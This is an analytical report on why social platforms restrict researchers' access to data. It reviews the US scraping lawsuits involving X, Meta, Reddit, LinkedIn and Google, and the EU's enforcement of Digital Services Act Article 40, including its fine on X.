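The evidence for a commercial motive is strongest for Reddit, which sells the data it restricts, has sued an AI developer over unpaid copying, and offers academics limited free access for non-commercial work. Privacy probably mattered as well, since the Pushshift archive kept posts that users had deleted. But unlike X, Reddit doesn't appear to have refused researchers because of what they study. The EU added Reddit to its list of very large online platforms in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services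 Act*), which may soon provide a better test of its motives. If Reddit mainly wants to protect its licences, it should be willing to approve even critical projects as long as the data stay secure.

Fairly strong evidence suggests that **X** wanted money when it ended free access in 2023. It introduced paid plans, told some researchers to pay or delete their data, and later directed rejected applicants to its price list. It urgently needed revenue of any kind, so it may not have been thinking mainly of AI developers. Money is a weaker explanation for its later conduct. The lawsuits, the rejection of research projects on misinformation, and the rule that researchers need permission to publish findings about abuse are moderate evidence that X also wanted to limit criticism. Cost probably played a small part, and privacy is the least convincing of X's stated reasons.

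**Meta.** Privacy and legal liability are by far the best explanation for Facebook's restrictions in 2018. There is moderate evidence that Meta closed CrowdTangle mainly because of embarrassing findings. Much of that evidence comes from Roose, whose lists had started the dispute, although his sources were several current and former employees. The explanation is weaker because Meta kept the tool open for three years after he wrote about it, and at the time Facebook still shared more engagement data than YouTube or TikTok. Meta may have designed the replacement partly to protect posts for its own AI, but there is no direct evidence of this.

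**TikTok.** There is too little evidence to tell whether money is TikTok's real reason. Its ban on researchers with commercial interests could be meant to protect either its users or the value of its data. Its request to see papers before publication suggests it is somewhat concerned about what researchers find. Nobody has published an account of TikTok's internal decisions like those available for Facebook and X.

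YouTube and Bluesky show that a platform can have valuable posts and still let researchers collect them. The European Commission lists YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn as platforms that give qualified researchers free access. EU law requires that access, so it is little evidence of what the companies would choose to do. But YouTube and Bluesky also received top ratings for openness in Brazil and the UK, where the EU's rules don't apply. Google gives up little by allowing access, though, since YouTube's API leaves out the videos.

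The commercial explanation is harder to apply to Bluesky, which gives away the same kind of text that X sells. But because Bluesky is a smaller rival, it may gain more from attracting users and outside developers than from charging for posts. Twitter also introduced its free API in its early years, so Bluesky's openness today is weak evidence of what it would do if it grew as large as X.

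## Do platforms have a legal right to sell posts and stop others copying them?

Platforms can sell their users' posts because users give them permission in the terms of service. That permission doesn't normally let a platform stop others from copying the posts, because users keep the copyright. American platforms have therefore sued scrapers under contract law, computer-access law and a law against bypassing technical barriers. Courts disagree about how far platforms can use these laws in place of copyright.

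### Who owns a post

The author of an original post usually owns the copyright in it, and X confirms this in its terms of service ("you own your Content"). Users also grant X a worldwide, royalty-free licence to copy, adapt and distribute their posts, and X may pass those rights on to other companies. X can therefore sell posts to an AI developer without asking or paying their authors. Reddit's users likewise keep ownership and grant Reddit a licence, according to PPC Land's coverage of Reddit's lawsuit against SerpApi, a company that sells scraped search results.

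Both licences are non-exclusive, so users can give the same rights to anyone else. A photographer who posts a picture of a flood on X can still sell it to a newspaper. If a stranger copies the picture, the photographer can sue for infringement but X can't, because under American law X's licence protects it against a claim by the photographer but gives it no rights against anyone else.

Copyright doesn't cover facts such as follower counts, and a two-word reply is probably too short to qualify. In the EU, a platform may have a separate right in the collection as a whole. Oh and colleagues explain that EU law can protect a database if someone has invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting its contents. American law has no equivalent, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1991 that effort alone isn't enough for copyright.

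X could demand ownership of users' posts, or an exclusive licence to them, but it would risk losing legal protections. American law generally shields platforms from liability for what other people publish on them and limits their liability for users' copyright infringement. A platform that owned every post would find it harder to argue that someone else was responsible for a defamatory one.

### The laws platforms use instead

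| Legal claim | What the platform has to show |
|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The scraper accepted the terms of service, broke them and caused a loss |
| Trespass to chattels (interfering with someone's property) | The scraping impaired the platform's servers |
| Computer-access law, such as the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | The scraper got into a computer system without authorisation |
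| Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) | The scraper bypassed a technical barrier that controls access to copyrighted work |
| Unjust enrichment or unfair competition | The scraper profited unfairly at the platform's expense |

A platform usually needs only one of these claims to succeed to get a court order against scraping, so the scraper has to defeat them all. McCarthy (2025), in *Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data*, points out that few targets have both the money and the will to fight back. A company whose business is scraping may decide to fight, but a university department probably won't.

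Lawyers for platforms and for scrapers can both cite hiQ v. LinkedIn, a dispute over scraped LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, warned that letting platforms decide who may collect public data could create "information monopolies". But LinkedIn eventually won by enforcing its user agreement, as the law professor Guy Rub notes in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*.

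### X v. Bright Data

In July 2023 X sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped data and scraping tools. Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the whole complaint in May 2024 (*Order Dismissing Complaint*, 2024). He treated Bright Data's use of X's servers separately from its copying and selling of posts.

X owns its servers, so it could in principle sue over damage to them. But it offered no facts showing that Bright Data's requests had harmed them. Alsup observed that a scraper may burden a server less than a person with a browser, because the scraper can request only the item it needs.

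X's claims over copying failed because Alsup held that federal copyright law displaced them, under a doctrine called conflict pre-emption. Under this doctrine, courts won't apply a state law, including the contract law that makes terms of service enforceable, if doing so would obstruct the purpose of a federal law.

He found that X's ban on scraping did this in several ways. It let X exclude others from its users' work. It also overrode fair use, the rule that people may sometimes copy protected work without permission or payment, for example to criticise it. And it let X control material, such as likes and user names, that Congress had left free for anyone to copy.

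Alsup wrote that X "wants it both ways" because it sought the legal protection of a company that doesn't own its users' posts while trying to control those posts as an owner would. X was also selling access to the posts, so he concluded that it objected to copying mainly when it wasn't paid.

Rub considers fair use the most important issue in the decision. A platform can fix a gap in its terms by rewriting them, but that won't help if federal law makes the ban itself unenforceable. If other courts adopt Alsup's approach, almost every ban on scraping could be open to challenge. Rub doubts that this ruling will settle the question. It came from a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it.

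X filed a more detailed complaint, and Alsup let part of it go ahead that November (US District Court for the Northern District of California's *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* (2024)). X now alleged that scrapers overloaded particular servers, that it was spending more than $100 million a year on extra capacity, and that Bright Data needed fake accounts and millions of changing internet addresses to get past X's limits. These details were enough to revive the claims about access, including breach of contract.

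Alsup again rejected the claims about copying. He compared X to a historian who assembles other people's quotations and raw facts in a manuscript. A second historian who copies only the quotations and facts may be behaving badly, but the first has no claim against her.

A scraper can therefore have the right to copy a post and still lose in court because of how it accessed the page. Alsup also provisionally accepted X's argument that it had lost fees because Bright Data's customers would otherwise have had to pay for X's API. A researcher who could never have afforded those fees doesn't cause that loss, but X could still sue her over server load or a fake account.

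Bright Data responded with antitrust claims, and in April 2025 Alsup largely refused to dismiss them. MLex's *X Corp. must face US antitrust claims in data-scraping case, judge rules* (2025) describes a term that bars X's data customers from ever buying from a business that scrapes X's public pages. Bright Data also alleges that X restricted its data to help Grok and xAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper* (2025). Internal documents supporting that allegation would be much better evidence of X's motives than the dates of its product launches. Alsup found only that the claims were plausible, and no final judgment appears to have followed by December 2026.

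### Scraping without an account

Meta lost a similar case against Bright Data in January 2024, on much narrower grounds. Meta's terms covered people who "use" Facebook and Instagram, and the court decided that collecting public pages while logged out didn't count as use. Bright Data once had accounts, but the terms didn't clearly ban scraping after those accounts had closed. The court decided the case on the evidence, without a trial, according to Proskauer (2024), the law firm that represented Bright Data. Meta then dropped the case.

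The ruling helps researchers who collect public pages without logging in, as long as the platform's terms resemble Meta's. A platform can respond by extending its terms to every visitor, as X has done, or by requiring people to log in. X says most of its content has been behind a login since July 2023. A login wall blocks simple scraping programs and also strengthens the platform's legal position, because anyone who opens an account has to accept the terms.

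Opening fake accounts is riskier still. LinkedIn accused two software companies, ProAPIs and Netswift, of using millions of fake accounts to collect profiles and posts. In September 2026 a California judge approved an agreement that requires the companies to stop mass scraping and delete what they took (Smalley (2026), in *LinkedIn wins court order blocking mass scraping of user data*). Because the companies settled, the order is weak evidence of whether LinkedIn's legal arguments would have succeeded at trial.

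### X v. Center for Countering Digital Hate

X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate is the most important one for researchers because X sued a research group. X claimed the centre broke X's terms by scraping posts for its reports about the platform. X wanted compensation for the advertising it lost after those reports came out.

Rub gives two main reasons why the court dismissed the case in March 2024. X couldn't recover those losses under the contract because nobody could have foreseen them when the centre accepted X's terms in 2019. The court also regarded the contract claim as a defamation claim in disguise. The First Amendment makes it hard to win damages over criticism, and X couldn't avoid that protection by suing over the research method instead of the findings.

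The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, welcomed the decision because the lawsuit had threatened research with "ruinous liability". But the court didn't establish a general right to scrape for research. Rub thinks platforms could deal with the point about foreseeable losses by warning users in their terms. He also notes that the free-speech defence helps only people a platform sues over what they said. A linguist who scraped posts to map regional slang might therefore have a weaker defence than a researcher who criticised X.

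X appealed, and at a hearing in autumn 2026 the Ninth Circuit's judges seemed unconvinced by its attempt to revive claims against the centre and a second nonprofit, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. One judge questioned the contract damages, and another doubted that the groups could be liable for publishing true information. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

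### Reddit against AI companies

Reddit has sued Anthropic over direct scraping of its site. It has also sued Perplexity and several data suppliers over Reddit posts taken from Google's search results. Reddit relies on different laws in the two cases.

Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025. Its claims include breach of contract, trespass to chattels, unjust enrichment and unfair competition. Reddit didn't claim copyright infringement, which would have been difficult because it doesn't own the posts. Anthropic moved the case to federal court, but by late September 2026 Judge Trina Thompson had sent it back (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). She found that Reddit's user agreement bound Anthropic. The ruling was about which court should hear the case, so Reddit still has to prove its claims.

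The second lawsuit, filed in New York in October 2025, concerns Reddit posts that the defendants allegedly took from Google's search results rather than from Reddit's own site. Google protects those results with SearchGuard, a system that blocks automated visitors with CAPTCHAs and other tests. Reddit alleges that SerpApi disguised its software as human visitors to get past SearchGuard, and that Perplexity used SerpApi's tool to collect extracts from Reddit for its answers. In its complaint, Reddit (2025) said that Perplexity's citations to Reddit had increased forty-fold after Reddit told it to stop.

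On 31 July 2026 the court allowed most of Reddit's DMCA claims to proceed. According to *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, SerpApi had argued that SearchGuard can't control access to pages that any human can read. The court disagreed, comparing the system to a door with facial recognition that opens for residents but not for other visitors. It also held that people who don't own the copyright can sue under the DMCA if the bypassing injured them.

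Reddit overcame the ownership problem partly by pointing to posts and comments it had written itself, which number in the tens of thousands out of 26 billion on the site. The court also accepted two other kinds of injury: SerpApi's tool had removed Perplexity's reason to buy a licence like those other AI companies had bought, and the defendants had undermined users' ability to delete their posts.

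But the court threw out Reddit's claims of unjust enrichment and unfair competition because they were in substance complaints about copying, which copyright law governs. Reddit has made the same two kinds of claim against Anthropic. The California court doesn't have to follow a New York ruling, but Anthropic will probably cite it.

Google has had less success with its own lawsuit against SerpApi. A California judge dismissed it in July 2026 because Google hadn't plausibly alleged that SearchGuard operated with the authority of the copyright owners of its search results (Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*). She dismissed the rest of the case on 9 November, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

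Reddit did better because it could describe its contracts in detail. Its users had licensed their posts to Reddit, and its agreement with Google restricted how Google could use the posts and required Google to guard against unauthorised access. *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing*, published by internetcases, concludes that businesses with clearly documented licences may be in a stronger position to sue.

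Selling data can therefore strengthen a platform's legal power to withhold it. The contracts help show that the platform authorised the barrier, and the fees help show what unpaid copying cost. This gives platforms another reason to license posts formally and control who else gets them. But it isn't a good reason to refuse researchers, since Reddit's main claims went ahead even though it offered non-commercial users a free API.

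### How barriers against AI companies affect researchers

Websites have traditionally used a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors should avoid, but a program can ignore it. In December 2025 a New York judge ruled in Ziff Davis v. OpenAI, a publisher's lawsuit, that ignoring the file doesn't breach the DMCA's ban on bypassing technical barriers (Sookman, 2025). Together with the ruling on SearchGuard, this gives platforms a reason to use technical barriers instead of robots.txt.

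If Reddit's theory succeeds at trial, a sociologist who bypasses one of these obstacles, such as a CAPTCHA, could face the same kind of claim as SerpApi, whatever she wanted the posts for. Techdirt's Mike Masnick describes these measures as toll booths that are aimed mainly at AI companies but also keep everyone else out (*Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, 2026).

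Reddit's restrictions on the Internet Archive also hinder historians and journalists, who use the Wayback Machine to check what a page looked like on a particular day. If a forum's moderators rewrite its rules after a scandal, an archived copy may be the only independent record of the old ones. If no copy was saved, researchers can't recreate it later, even if Reddit gives them full access to its current site.

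Contract bans can also deter research without a lawsuit. Lancieri and colleagues report that journals are often wary of papers based on disputed data, and that some accept research only if the company studied has authorised the use of its data. A platform can keep a study out of those journals by withholding permission, even if a court would not enforce its terms. University ethics boards may be cautious for similar reasons, but there is less evidence about them. The Danish survey found such caution among researchers but didn't show how often an ethics board had caused it.

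Researchers may have more freedom when volunteers collect data for them. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had kept Perplexity's AI agent off Amazon's site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports the court's reasoning that customers who send the agent to act for them are themselves accessing Amazon's computers. The same reasoning might protect a project whose volunteers install a browser tool that records the ads they see. But the ruling concerned computer-access law, so a platform could still accuse the volunteers of breaking its terms.

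### Should researchers and AI companies face the same rules?

Platforms have legitimate reasons to resist mass scraping. X told the court that scrapers account for 3 to 5 percent of its total traffic, but up to 20 percent at some moments and 99 percent of requests to some parts of the site. X estimates that scraping costs it more than $100 million a year, which would be more than the $88 million increase in its data licensing revenue in 2025. Alsup had to assume that X's figures were true at that stage, so nobody has yet tested them in court.

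Platforms have a stronger argument about deletion, which protects users as well as the company. People who write about addiction or infertility may be more candid if they know they can remove a post later. X made a similar point about California's privacy law, arguing that the company can't make sure a post is deleted once an anonymous scraper has a copy. Alsup replied that X could bring a privacy claim if that was its concern, but hadn't.

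Platforms also object to free riding. They pay for servers and moderation, and a scraper can then sell the data it copies or use it to build a competing product. In its dispute with Bright Data, X argued that it doesn't have to let rivals "free ride" on its platform (Eslinger, 2025, *X Says It Doesn't Owe Rivals 'Free Ride' In Data Scraping Row*). The objection is most convincing against an AI company that could easily afford a licence, but less so when it comes from a platform whose users wrote the posts for free, as SerpApi (2026) pointed out when it asked the court to dismiss Reddit's case.

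These arguments apply much less to most researchers. A program that visits 500 profiles a night puts very little load on X's servers, and a study of hate speech doesn't compete with Grok. The concern about deleted posts applies to researchers too, but a university can promise to remove those posts and let someone check that it has. A law or contract could therefore limit how fast researchers collect posts, require them to remove deleted ones and forbid commercial use, without banning scraping altogether.

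American judges could draw some of this distinction themselves. Rub suggests that under Alsup's approach a court could treat a contract with a nonprofit differently from one with a business, and a rule that protects privacy differently from one that only protects sales. But researchers would learn whether they were safe only after a platform sued them, which is one reason Lancieri and colleagues want legislation to protect them.

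EU copyright law already gives research organisations more freedom to copy than it gives others. Oh and colleagues explain that anyone may copy material they can lawfully access in order to analyse it by computer, unless the owner has opted out, for example through robots.txt. Research organisations doing scientific work can ignore the opt-out, and a contract can't take that right away. But this exception doesn't require a platform to provide an API or remove a login wall, and it is unclear whether it covers training an AI model.

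## How far does EU law override a platform's wish to refuse or charge?

Under EU law, a large platform can't refuse a qualifying researcher because access might hurt its data sales. The European Commission thinks it can't charge for public data either. Both positions rest on Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. But platforms decide for themselves who qualifies for public data, so they can refuse a researcher first and defend the refusal later. X had been under the duty to share public data for 27 months when the Commission fined it.

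### Two routes to the data

A researcher who wants public posts, comments or counts applies to the platform under Article 40(12). A researcher who wants non-public data, such as which videos a platform recommended to teenagers, applies to a regulator under Article 40(4). Each EU country has one such regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its EU base makes the final decision and sends the platform a formal request for the data.

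The route to non-public data opened in October 2025. The Commission had adopted the detailed rules that July, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*.

| | Public data: Article 40(12) | Non-public data: Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Any researcher, with or without an institution | Researchers affiliated to a research organisation |
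| Who decides | The platform | The coordinator |
| Permitted purpose | Understanding systemic risks in the EU | Understanding those risks and assessing what the platform does about them |
| When the platform may object | The applicant doesn't meet the conditions | The platform doesn't have the data, or access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, including trade secrets |

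"Systemic risks" include the spread of illegal content, harm to children, and threats to elections and fundamental rights. A linguist who wants to map regional slang probably has no right to data unless she can connect her project to one of these risks.

Both routes require researchers to be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, keep the data secure and ask only for what the project needs. Vetted researchers, who use the non-public route, must also agree to publish their results free of charge.

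A regulator judges researchers' applications for secret data, yet the company itself judges applications for data that anyone can see.

### Which commercial worries the conditions answer

Several of these conditions protect a company that sells users' posts. The independence requirement keeps out AI developers that would otherwise need a licence, and the disclosure of funding makes it harder for them to get the data through a cooperative professor. The security requirement reduces the risk that a copy will leak. Because researchers must show that they need the data, they can't use a study of one election to justify copying a whole archive.

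The trade-secret provision is more useful for protecting ranking and advertising systems than for protecting posts. Suppose a vetted researcher asks for the signals that TikTok uses to rank videos. TikTok has 15 days to ask the coordinator to change the request, and it must propose another way of giving her what she needs. It might offer to let her analyse the signals in a secure environment instead of downloading them. The coordinator then has 15 days to decide.

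Neither route lets a platform object because it would lose sales. Recital 97, an explanatory passage at the start of the DSA, states that "consideration of the commercial interests of providers should not lead to a refusal". It suggests technical protections such as data vaults instead. Platforms get no compensation for the risk that remains, so EU lawmakers have in effect made them bear it.

Platforms can easily misuse the independence condition, because Article 40 doesn't define it. X's application form asked about an organisation's board members, shareholders and grant recipients, and about "indirect" sources of funding. Two researchers told the European Commission they suspected that X was using the form to work out who funds research in the field. X replied that the details about organisations were optional examples of how to show independence, and that other EU laws also require openness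 about funding. It would be reasonable to ask whether an applicant owns an AI start-up, but the names of a university's board members reveal much less about whether a doctoral student will pass posts to such a company.

### Why the Commission ruled against X's fees

Article 40(12) began to apply to X on 28 August 2023, a few months after the company ended free academic access. Until 9 November, X had no application process for researchers. They could buy one of its commercial plans or, as X later told the European Commission, email a general address for questions about EU rules. X had never told researchers that they could request data through that address, and none did.

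X argued that charging for its API was not an infringement. The Commission replied that platforms "shall give" access, which it takes to mean for free, and that fees would endanger a system meant to help outsiders investigate risks. It pointed out that regulators wouldn't have to pay for data under Article 40 either, even though the law doesn't mention fees there. The Commission added that even if fees were allowed, they could only cover the cost of supplying the data and couldn't be part of a company's commercial strategy.

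A law can require access without deciding who pays, so the words "shall give" don't settle whether a platform may charge. The law's purpose is a stronger argument against charging, because few of the people it is meant to help could afford $5,000 a month. A court might allow a small fee that only covered costs, but that wouldn't justify X's prices, which were the same for researchers as for businesses.

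### How X handled applications

X introduced an application form for researchers on 9 November 2023, after the European Commission had asked how it was complying. It received 143 applications by the end of that year and approved none of them before 26 January 2024. By 8 May 2024 it had approved 4.7 percent of the applications it had decided. The totals are redacted in the public version of the Commission's decision, but X had given 12 researchers access by then, which implies it had decided about 255 applications.

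X's reading of the law is better evidence that it was unfair than its low approval rate, since many of the applications may have been weak. Article 40(12) requires researchers to use the data "solely" for research that contributes to understanding systemic risks in the EU. X took this to mean that the use of the data had to serve that aim "directly and exclusively", and rejected projects that seemed broader. The Commission decided that "solely" limits what researchers do with the data, not how broad a project may be.

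*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) gives the example of an American researcher who studies attempts to manipulate elections in several countries, some of them in the EU. X would have turned her down for being outside the EU, for studying how people misuse X instead of how X works, and for collecting posts about other countries. Under the Commission's reading of Article 40, none of these is a valid reason, as long as comparing countries helps to explain the risk to European elections.

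X rejected at least two applicants because they worked outside the EU. It knew from the start where they were, yet it asked them for more information and then took over a month to answer. One complained that he had spent four months replying to questions before X mentioned his location.

X's strictness also changed the research it approved. One successful applicant told the Commission that they had written a proposal so cautious that it would be "impossible for X to reject". The proposal covered misinformation in an election, and X still asked three times for confirmation that the project wouldn't look at misinformation more broadly. The approval rate doesn't reflect this effect, because a narrowed study still counts as an approval.

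X let approved researchers download a million posts a month, a tenth of what Twitter's academic programme had allowed. One of them reported on 3 March 2024 that this wasn't enough. X asked for detailed justifications over several months, and by late September it apparently still hadn't decided. The Commission found that a fixed limit breaks the law when it keeps necessary data from a qualified researcher. An industry specialist had said that raising the limit would be neither complicated nor costly.

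X won one point. It normally granted access for six months at a time, even to a researcher whose project ran until September 2026. The Commission at first objected to this, but later accepted that the six-month period didn't in itself break the law. By then X had granted extensions to all four researchers who had asked for one.

### The right to scrape

The decision requires X to let qualified researchers scrape public data. X's terms banned scraping without written permission. X argued that researchers could have asked for permission but none had. The European Commission replied that X had never advertised this option, and that having to ask would cause the "undue delay" that Article 40(12) forbids. It relied on recital 98, under which platforms "should not prevent" qualifying researchers from using public data.

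Some studies are impossible without scraping. To test how X recommends posts, a researcher can follow different accounts, or click on different subjects, and record how the feed changes. X's API doesn't allow this. The API also doesn't supply everything that visitors can see. For example, it left out warnings on sensitive content and labels on posts whose reach X had restricted, so a study of X's content moderation that relied on the API would miss some of the evidence.

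The ruling removes X's contractual ban but leaves its technical barriers in place. X may still check who is scraping and block people who aren't qualified researchers. According to Marsh and Seiling, a blocked researcher would have to contact X and prove that she qualified, after which X could exempt her IP address. She could lose several days of an election campaign this way, even though she had the right to scrape.

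The exemption doesn't cover privacy law either. A researcher who scrapes posts has to protect the personal data in them herself, whereas a platform that supplies posts through an API can replace names with codes first. Under Recital 98, platforms should do that unless it would make the research impossible.

### The reply to X's property and lost-revenue arguments

X had argued that being forced to allow scraping would interfere with its property and its freedom to do business. The European Commission answered mainly that it had asked X to admit only qualified researchers, who are far fewer than the businesses and governments X was worried about. X could still exclude everyone else, so the Commission said the exemption wouldn't cause the technical and financial harm that X predicted.

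This is convincing about server load and lost sales, but less so about impostors. If researchers don't need permission in advance, X may not discover that a scraper works for an AI company until after the posts have been copied. X already faces that risk from scrapers who ignore its terms, but a company that could plausibly claim to be doing research would now also have an excuse.

On trade secrets, X claimed that outsiders could gain a commercial advantage by analysing public data in bulk. The Commission replied that recital 97, on which X relied, mostly concerns non-public data, and that under it platforms should in any case protect their secrets without refusing access. The research is also often meant to find patterns that no single post shows, such as a network of fake accounts.

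The Commission also rejected X's claim that Article 40(12) couldn't take effect until there were detailed rules. X had pointed to a clause requiring the Commission to adopt such rules, but that clause covers access for regulators and vetted researchers, not access to public data. So other platforms can't use the lack of detailed rules as a reason to wait.

### Was the fine large enough?

The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, including €40 million for not giving researchers adequate access to data. The rest was for X's misleading "verified" badges and its inadequate archive of adverts.

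The €40 million fine works out to about €1.5 million for each month of the infringement. That is far more than X could have earned from researchers' fees, but only about half of the growth in its data licensing revenue in 2025. A fine of this size makes it pointless to charge academics, but it may not persuade a company to give them free access if it believes that doing so would endanger its sales to everyone else.

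When the European Commission set the fine, it considered what X might have gained by breaking the law. This included fees from researchers and advertising that X might have kept because researchers couldn't examine the platform's risks. The Commission was lenient because the DSA was new and this was the Commission's first decision of this kind, so later fines could be higher.

The maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission calculated that limit from all the businesses Musk controls, and it made him personally liable for the fine along with the companies that own X. Fabbri (2026) argues in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that large platforms probably fear having their inner workings exposed more than fines of this size. If so, the orders that came with the fine matter more than the money. If X doesn't carry out those orders, it also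 faces daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover.

### The appeal and the action plan

Musk is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US government. The decision lets X provide a financial guarantee instead of paying while the case continues. The judges could uphold the fine but interpret Article 40(12) more narrowly than the Commission does, for instance by allowing platforms to charge for their costs or to require permission for scraping. Until they rule, the Commission's reading is the best guide for other platforms, but it isn't settled law.

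In January 2026 the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee published a partly redacted copy of the decision, which it called a secret act of censorship. The part about researchers doesn't require X to remove any posts. As Marsh and Seiling point out, it concerns data that X already sells to anyone who pays $5,000 a month. Both work for organisations that campaign for access or monitor it, but the decision supports them on this point.

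X meanwhile had to write a corrective plan, which the European Commission accepted on 16 July 2026, according to *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). X promised free access for eligible researchers, faster and better screening of applications, and new terms that let those researchers scrape public data. It has until mid-January 2027 to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit.

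The Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, had advised a month earlier that the plan was insufficient. It considered the proposed changes partly adequate but objected to the audit arrangements. The Commission accepted the plan anyway, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. The Commission didn't explain the Board's objection in its announcement.

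The audit matters because X could formally keep most of these promises and still turn people away. A useful audit would examine a sample of rejected applications, measure how long applicants waited, and compare what the API returns with what the site shows. Marsh and Seiling expect platforms to change their reasons for refusal, now that they can no longer safely rely on location, affiliation or a narrow idea of systemic risk. Platforms may instead find fault with an applicant's data protection or independence from commercial interests, which are harder for outsiders to check.

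If X meets every deadline, researchers will have waited almost three and a half years from the start of the legal duty to get the access it requires, which is long enough to finish some doctorates.

### Meta and TikTok: free access to poor data

Meta and TikTok already give qualified researchers free access, so the dispute with them is mostly about the quality of that access. The European Commission opened proceedings over TikTok in February 2024 and over Facebook and Instagram that April. In October 2025, it preliminarily found that both companies had made access burdensome and often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. The companies can contest these findings. Both investigations were still open when the Commission fined X in December 2025.

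A company can protect its sales by supplying incomplete data, but gaps can also result from bugs or a small budget. Bai and Gu found that TikTok's research API understated views but overstated comments and shares, which looks more like carelessness than an attempt to make the platform seem better or worse.

Quotas are another poor measure of openness. X defended its limit of a million posts a month by claiming that other platforms were stricter. The Commission replied that TikTok allowed up to 100,000 records a day, or about three million a month. X's figure for YouTube was the free allowance that anyone gets, which researchers can ask YouTube to raise. Still, three million records with the wrong view counts may be less useful to a researcher than 300,000 accurate ones.

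This gives researchers a practical reason to want both API access and scraping. If a team can download a million videos through the API and scrape a random thousand of them from the site, it can estimate how often the API is wrong. A platform that bans scraping stops researchers from finding out whether it is complying with the law.

### Why Reddit is a test

The European Commission designated Reddit a very large online platform under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. Reddit had declared 57.2 million monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*. It has four months to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so it must give qualified researchers access to data from the end of December. Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, will work with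 the Commission on enforcement, CyberInsider reports.

Reddit earns a larger known share of its income from selling posts than any other platform under this duty. Researchers want to study those same posts, and Reddit's contracts with Google and OpenAI are coming up for renewal just as the duty begins. If platforms refuse researchers for commercial reasons, Reddit has more reason than most to limit their access.

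Free access for researchers should do little to weaken Reddit's position in those talks. Google can't use Article 40(12) to get posts for Gemini, because it isn't independent of commercial interests and training a chatbot isn't research on systemic risks. The threat to Reddit comes from leaks and impostors, and Reddit can reduce both by checking applicants properly.

X's case suggests that a rate limit becomes illegal once it keeps a qualified researcher from data she needs. Reddit's free, rate-limited API may therefore not satisfy Article 40(12), even if Reddit believes it does. For example, a study of how a rumour spread through 3,000 forums during an election might need every comment posted in them for a month. Reddit would then have to raise its limits or supply the comments in another way.

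Reddit's secure system for academics could be the best compromise for large requests, but it probably can't be the only option, because the Commission's ruling lets qualified researchers collect public posts themselves. Reddit would have to exempt these researchers from its ban on scraping, as X has promised to do. It could still block unidentified crawlers, but it would need a quick way to let researchers through.

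Reddit plans to test putting the site behind a login, but this is unlikely to end the duty. X put most of its content behind a login in 2023, and the Commission still treated those posts as publicly accessible. A login wall could still end the duty if it drove away enough casual visitors, because the Commission removes a platform from the list if it stays below 45 million users for a year. Reddit would have to lose about a fifth of its EU users, which would cost it far more in advertising than it could save by refusing researchers.

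The maximum fine gives Reddit a strong financial reason to comply. It is 6 percent of global revenue, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). Based on Reddit's 2025 revenue, that would be about $132 million, nearly as much as all its non-advertising revenue that year. The fine on X suggests that an actual penalty would be well below the maximum and take years to impose.

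Reddit's decisions on individual applications will be better evidence of its motives than its policies are. If it gives linguists and economists generous access but rejects people who study harassment, it is more likely to be avoiding scrutiny than protecting its licences. Outsiders will notice this pattern only if applicants share their rejection letters, as some did after X refused them.

OpenAI, one of the companies that buy Reddit's posts, now has the same duty, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on the same day it designated Reddit. It is unclear how much of ChatGPT counts as public data, since most answers appear only to the person who asked. Researchers who want to know which sources ChatGPT uses when people ask about an election may have to go through a coordinator.

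### What the law leaves open

Article 40 neither allows nor forbids researchers to train AI models on the data they receive. Training a model to recognise hate speech in order to measure how common it is looks like research on systemic risks. But X's developer agreement restricts training models, and the European Commission didn't list that restriction among the things X should change. Marsh and Seiling add that it is unclear how strictly the word "solely" limits the use of the data. If a university builds a hate speech detector for a qualifying study and later lets a company use it, the data have arguably served a second purpose.

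**Sharing datasets.** The decision quotes X's rule against sharing data obtained under the DSA but doesn't order X to remove the rule. A second team that wants to check a result may therefore have to apply to X separately. Platforms have a legitimate interest in preventing public copies, but letting one qualified researcher pass data to another would hardly increase the risk of a leak.

**Appeals.** Marsh and Seiling say it is still unclear how a researcher can challenge an unfounded refusal to share public data. Researchers can report a refusal to the authorities, and the Commission interviewed researchers and experts for its case against X. That case led to a fine and an action plan, but it didn't get data for the people X had refused. If a platform wrongly rejects a study of next month's election, the study is lost at once, while any penalty would come years later. This is the largest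 gap in the law for anyone worried about commercial motives, because a platform can gain from delay even if it eventually loses.

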